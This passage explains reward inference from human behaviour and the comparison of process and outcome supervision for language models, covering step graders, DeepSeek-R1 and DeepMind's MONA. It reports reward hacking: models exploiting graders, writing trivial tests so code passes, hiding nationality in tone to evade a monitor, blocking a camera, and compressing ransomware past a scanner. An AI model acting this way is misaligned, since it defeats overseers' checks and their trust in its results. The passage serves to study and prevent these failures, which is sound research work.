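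They also argue that the true explanation is longer than the contrived ones. It would have to include how strong each human bias is, for instance why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but even without it, simplicity fails to single out the true explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the explanation that someone wants to arrive late and is bad at it is about as simple as the explanation that they want to arrive early and are good at it.

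Their poker example applies this to beliefs. Alice has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob is very unlikely to have the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe he has the winning hand because he is so confident. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals, depending on what she believes about Bob's cards.

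People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions. Asking the driver to explain also relies on the normative assumption that people usually answer such questions honestly. Marklund and Van Roy's method for separating beliefs from goals in choices between clips depends on assumptions about how people choose, too.

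Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies only when the planning process is unknown. If the program assumes that people plan sensibly given their beliefs, their behaviour limits which beliefs and goals are possible. They accept that some ambiguity remains, as in the bridge example, where many combinations of p and d satisfy the inequality even though the driver plans perfectly.

### Learning the bias from data

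A programmer could write a known bias into the planner, but the wrong bias can make things worse. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take. A program that assumes the student is short-sighted might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

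Shah and colleagues tried to use a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the goals of 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, and it learned the planner from those. In the other, they gave it no goals, but started with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

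They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small mazes. Some were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and some overestimated or underestimated the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random mistakes. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that an agent collected when it planned with the inferred reward.

| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
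|---|---|
| As optimal | 67% |
| As optimal apart from random mistakes | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 85–86% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | −4% to 3% |

The bottom row matches what the impossibility result predicts. Without known goals or a starting point near optimal planning, the program learned nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted.

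The learned models helped least when the demonstrator was wrong about the world. When demonstrators misjudged the risk of slipping, the models did roughly as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, and sometimes slightly worse, but using them did not require knowing in advance which assumption was better. The models helped most when demonstrators gave in to temptation and also made random mistakes.

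Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation gave 98% of the maximum reward, and the learned planners gave about 87%. But the exact calculation averaged only 72% across all 12 demonstrators, because it failed badly with some that made random mistakes. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learned planners with what psychologists know about human biases. They used no human demonstrators, and real people may plan differently from one task to the next.

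### Options the demonstrator never considered

A driver new in town may take the ring road without knowing the bridge exists. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

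The robot makes its error when it turns the exponentials from the bridge example into probabilities, because it divides each one by their sum over all the options it thinks the person considered. If the new driver considered only the ring road, the sum should have only one term. The probability is then 1 whatever the driver wants, so the trip is no evidence about the driver's goals. If the robot adds the bridge to the sum, it treats the same trip as evidence that the driver dislikes the bridge.

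Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They measured how much reward a robot learning from these demonstrations lost when it was wrong about which routes the person had considered. In at least half of the trials in every condition, it lost nothing because the error was too small to change its behaviour. When the person had considered the best route and the robot assumed they had also considered routes they hadn't, the robot did very slightly better on average than when it assumed the correct set of routes.

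The losses were greater when the person had overlooked the best route. If the robot's set of routes included everything the person had considered, it lost 0.23 points on average. If the person had also considered routes that the robot left out, the average loss was 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7. Suppose someone knows only two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves out the worse route and adds some short, safe ones, the person appears to have picked the worst route available. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

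Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large set of options, which makes this reversal less likely. But this doesn't prevent the peanut error, where the robot's set was too large. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end of a journey. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and it lost 0.67 points as a result.

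### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They did this by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the demonstrations, and they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

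They also proved a reassuring result under an added condition:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model's predictions

The error on the right measures how far the person's actual choices differ from the model's predictions for someone with the same goals, weighting each situation by how often the person is in it. Halving this error halves the limit on the error in the reward. The number c measures how sharply the predicted choices depend on the reward. The condition roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this fails, but in their experiments, which included real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

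This result helps little in the bridge example, because the model's error there is large. With the same β as before, a driver who expects the bridge to take 34 minutes takes the ring road on about 86% of trips, while a model that assumes correct beliefs predicts 5%, so the limit on the error in the reward is also loose. The result still gives researchers a reason to improve their models of what people believe, since each improvement tightens the limit when the result's condition holds.

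A demonstrator's mistake can even be useful to an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better. An observer who knows about the optimism can learn which reward this person prefers, while one who assumes good judgement may conclude that the person doesn't mind falling in.

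## Grading each step of a language model's reasoning

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, so a person can grade that reasoning instead of demonstrating the task. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step towards it and therefore encodes someone's belief about what good reasoning looks like.

### One algebra problem, marked two ways

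Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate step marking with a school problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The usual solution calls it x:

1. x / (3x − 7) = 2/5
2. 5x = 2(3x − 7)
3. 5x = 6x − 14
4. x = 14

An outcome reward gives 1 for the answer 14 and 0 for anything else, while a process reward marks each line. Suppose a model fails to double the 7 in line 3, gets x = 7, and then doubles its answer "because the fraction is 2/5". It reaches 14 and earns the full outcome reward, but a process reward would penalise line 3. A model that gets the first three lines right and then writes x = −14 earns no outcome reward.

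Another model might start with a guess. If the numerator were 10, the denominator would have to be 25, but 3 × 10 − 7 is 23, which is 2 short. If the numerator were 12, the denominator would have to be 30, but 3 × 12 − 7 is 29, which is 1 short. Adding 2 to the numerator reduces the shortfall by 1, so the numerator is 14. This reasoning is valid because the shortfall changes at a steady rate. But a grader who expects an equation may mark down "suppose the numerator is 10", since the numerator isn't 10. Training would then steer the model away from a sound method.

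Marking instructions differ on such cases. Lightman and colleagues let people label a step neutral if it was valid but a poor suggestion. *VersaPRM* (2025) says a logical step can count as good even if it leads nowhere, but a correct step counts as bad if it takes extensive effort to check, which penalises difficult insights as well as vague claims.

How the step scores are combined also matters. If every correct step earned 1 point, a model could earn more by restating what it had already shown. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the grader's confidence in each step, so four steps at 95% score 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and ten steps score about 0.60. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward for each step as the logarithm of the grader's confidence in it, which is never above zero. Extra steps then earn nothing, but the model may gain by leaving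 out steps the grader would doubt.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. One version of the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, while another learned to imitate solutions written by people.

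They also trained two graders, models that score solutions. The outcome grader learned from whether final answers were right. The step grader learned from people who marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. In each test, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a grader helped pick one. The last column shows how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

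| What the model learned from | What picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
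| Human solutions, then outcome grader | Outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Learning from answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as learning from human solutions, but much more faulty reasoning. One model trained on answers alone reached a correct total after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy because each comes from 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 8% if both raters had to find an error, and 32% if one was enough.

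The outcome grader reduced faulty reasoning almost as much as the step grader. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the right-or-wrong labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

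Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a stronger model and the harder competition problems in a collection called MATH. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and these labels were used to train a step grader. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, 21.8% of the final answers were wrong. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, chemistry and physics, the error rate was 27.1% with the step grader, 36.2% with an outcome grader and 38.7% with a majority vote. The two graders had learned from different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller test that used the same solutions for both.

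Uesato and colleagues used their graders both to train the model and to choose among its answers. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among answers from a fixed model, and judged the graders only by whether the chosen final answers were correct. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method as directly training a model to reason in ways people endorse, but this experiment didn't test that. The difference matters because a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes during training, which a fixed model can't do.

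### Why DeepSeek rejected step rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned much of its reasoning from outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial version, R1-Zero, which received one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format. Programs checked the answer and the format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit.

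DeepSeek tried a step grader early in the project but abandoned it for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Third, DeepSeek wrote that a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the model finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

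The step grader ranked finished answers well, as Lightman and colleagues had found, but its benefits in training didn't justify the extra computation. DeepSeek adds that its own failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about human prejudgement. R1-Zero's success fits this idea but doesn't establish it. It does show that a large model can do without step rewards on problems with checkable answers. Two smaller models made no meaningful progress in DeepSeek's early experiments, although a small model specialised in mathematics later did.

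R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. This reward encouraged readable reasoning, which people wanted for its own sake, so a small loss of accuracy could be worthwhile.

### Measuring a step by what follows it

Developers can also avoid asking anyone whether a step looks right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, have a model continue the solution several times from the step in question, and a program checks each final answer. They label the step in one of two ways:

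- soft label = the share of continuations that reach the right answer
- hard label = 1 if any continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise

Suppose 7 of 8 continuations from "5x = 2(3x − 7)" reach 14. The soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. After "suppose the numerator is 10", a model unfamiliar with the guessing method might reach 14 only once in 8 attempts, giving a soft label of 0.125, while one that knew the method might succeed every time, giving a soft label of 1. The label therefore depends on the abilities of the model that writes the continuations, though no longer on a grader's taste.

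Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human judgements of 160 steps. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the hard labels were correct. More continuations made them less accurate, because one lucky recovery makes a bad step look good. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering, at least one recovers 34% of the time with four continuations and 81% of the time with 16. Larger models gave better labels, and the labels were much worse when the model hadn't seen the questions in its own training.

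Wang and colleagues then trained a grader on the hard labels and used it to reward another model at every step. The model's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome grader supplied the reward. The step grader had been better than a majority vote at choosing among the model's answers before the model's training, but it was slightly worse afterwards, at 41.1% against 42.3%. They think the grader was no longer strong enough to supervise the improved model.

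A reward equal to the chance of success also confuses reward with value. A model in a promising position could collect it again by adding a line that achieves nothing. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding the change in the chance of success instead. If a step raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.875, it earns 0.375, and a line that merely repeats an earlier one earns about 0. Over a whole solution, the changes telescope like the differences in Ng and colleagues' potentials:

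(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀

At the end, p_T is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, while p₀ depends only on the question. If the changes were measured exactly, a wrong answer could never earn more reward than a right answer to the same question. In practice, a trained model predicts the changes, and its errors can let a wrong answer earn more.

In this method, a separate model called the prover writes the continuations. If the prover could solve the problem from any position, no step would register as progress. The same would be true if it always failed, as happened in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph puzzle. The developer therefore has to choose a prover whose success depends on the steps that matter. A search for answers guided by predicted progress was over 8% more accurate than one guided by an outcome grader, and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times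 as efficiently.

### Models that exploit the grader

*VeriGate* (2026) supports DeepSeek's worry about exploitation, warning that models trained directly on a step grader's scores can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook points out that if the grader rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

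*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step grader without human labels or known answers. Models trained on its scores still exploited it, though less often and less severely. Researchers who propose a new method have an interest in stressing the faults of older ones, so it is more persuasive when they admit a fault in their own.

Graders also perform poorly on unfamiliar material. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step graders typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models merely prompted to criticise each step.

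One remedy is to make the process reward depend on the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a coding method called Posterior-GRPO that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program runs correctly. But a model that never writes a working program gets no guidance from this reward.

Judging steps is harder still when the model is an agent that uses tools. An algebra step is usually right or wrong, but opening a file or running a search may prove useful only much later. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the value of such an action has to be estimated from eventual outcomes, so the estimate again depends on whichever model continues from that point. The paper proposes using a program to check each operation against its declared inputs and outputs. This can catch an operation that returns text instead of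 a number, but it can't detect when an operation works correctly but doesn't help with the task.

When a model looks up documents, a step can be logical and still rest on a passage that doesn't support it. *PRO-Step* (2026) therefore trains a grader to check both the logic and the evidence. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step grading to laboratory protocols and separately judges each protocol as a whole. Both work in areas where errors are harder to define than in mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had called it an open question whether process supervision's success would carry over to fields such as medicine, law and biology.

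### When the result can be checked without knowing the route

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. Machine-checked proofs come closest to allowing such a measurement. A person states the theorem in a formal language, and a program accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

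One example is the statement that if A is true, then B implies A. A formal proof assumes A, assumes B, repeats A, and concludes that B implies A. Repeating A without using B may look like a mistake to a human reader, but the rules allow it. The program checks whether each step is valid, not whether it looks promising. To earn a reward for an accepted proof, a model therefore has to reason soundly, but it can use any valid approach. The designer can still state a theorem that doesn't mean what they intended.

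A correct number is weaker evidence, since two errors can cancel out, as in the algebra example. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that automatic checks can also reject correct answers. A program that accepts only "14" might reject "fourteen". Software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. DeepSeek had no dependable check for tasks such as writing. It limited reinforcement learning on them to a few hundred steps because longer training risked the model exploiting the learned grader.

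### The case for supervising process

Some important tasks have no timely outcome to reward. A government can't wait 20 years to learn whether an AI system's advice was good, then repeat the experiment thousands of times. Before Uesato and colleagues tested the idea, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued in a blog post for supervising the process, because people can often split a long task into short ones that they know how to judge. To find out whether a food supplement is safe, a system could search for trials, assess the methods of each one, and weigh the results. If every part is sound, people have a reason to trust the conclusion before they see its consequences.

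The argument also concerns safety. A system that maximises a measured outcome benefits from anything that raises the measurement, including tampering with it. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction. It could steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, later changes in their preferences don't affect the reward for that action, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to cause those changes. A developer could also penalise manipulation, but only where someone can detect it.

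Developers will be tempted to abandon process supervision because they can usually improve a measured result by adjusting all the parts of a system together, after which the parts no longer have separate functions that people can check. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured designs because they performed better. Process supervision also requires people to know what a good process is. In Uesato and colleagues' example, a computer chip's power consumption and area are easy to measure, but judging each step of its design takes detailed expertise.

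### MONA: rewarding a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method along these lines at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and the agent learns to maximise only its immediate reward, including that forecast:

- ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards
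- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval as a kind of reward shaping. As in TAMER, the person looks ahead so that the agent doesn't have to. The method targets multi-step cheating, in which an early action sets up a reward that the agent collects later. They tested it in three simulated tasks.

In the first, a language model had to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. It received one reward for writing valid, correct tests, regardless of how much they covered, and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers and every test uses a prime, code that always answers "yes" will pass.

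Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing either varied or trivial tests, and its code then earns 0.6 points for passing 60% of the varied tests or 1 point for passing all the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the totals, 1.6 and 2, and so favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the model's choice of tests earns 1 point either way, so the later reward gives it no reason to make them trivial. In the experiment, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected how it learned.

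In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

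Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it encouraged mentions of nationality. The models trained in the ordinary way still hid nationality in their tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence for ignoring later rewards than for the quality of the overseer's approval.

In the third task, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole for 1 point. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn 2 points by parking one box in front of the camera and then pushing both in. Each step subtracted only 0.01, so the second point was worth up to 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but MONA agents didn't. The overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the designers had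 in effect supplied the solution. With less accurate forecasts, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but it could still do so without cheating.

### Why the forecast must stay a forecast

Farquhar and colleagues also replaced the overseer's opinion with a measurement, much as in *Math-Shepherd*. In the loan task, a frozen copy of a model decided on each rewritten application, and that decision determined the approval the model in training received. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy, even though it still maximised only its immediate reward.

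Grading a step by its continuations can therefore help or harm, depending on how reliable the final check is. With a reliable check, as in algebra, the continuations can correct a grader who wrongly dislikes an unusual step. But a step also earns reward if it begins a trick that games the check, even one the overseer would never have approved.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that lists the expected answer to each test. The agent still has a reason to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps short enough for people to judge accurately, which becomes harder as systems grow more capable. Their tests with language models had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

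### What people can foresee and what they would miss

A MONA agent learns only from steps whose usefulness its overseer can see in advance. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would be very unlikely to learn such a move. A trainer's foresight limits a TAMER agent in the same way.

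People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised, which makes the limit less strict. A grader who had never seen the guessing method for the fraction problem might approve it after a short explanation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting agents explain their actions, or using research teams and prediction markets to make the forecasts. But an explanation can mislead. Traders in a market might also notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.

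The disadvantage of this limit is greatest when the reward measures success exactly. In Go or a machine-checked proof, a surprising strategy that earns the reward has succeeded, so there is little reason to forbid it. In the loan task, though, the extra score came from using information the model was supposed to ignore. When an overseer can't tell a brilliant strategy from a fault in the measurement, foreseeable behaviour is more valuable, especially if a mistake would have serious consequences.

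In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the possible harm was limited and developers could probably detect most cheating. They recommended improving monitoring first, but warned that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. In their example, an agent that earns money by emailing ransomware learns to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it.

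Developers can also compromise by letting the agent plan a limited number of steps ahead. In the camera task, planning further ahead tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera.
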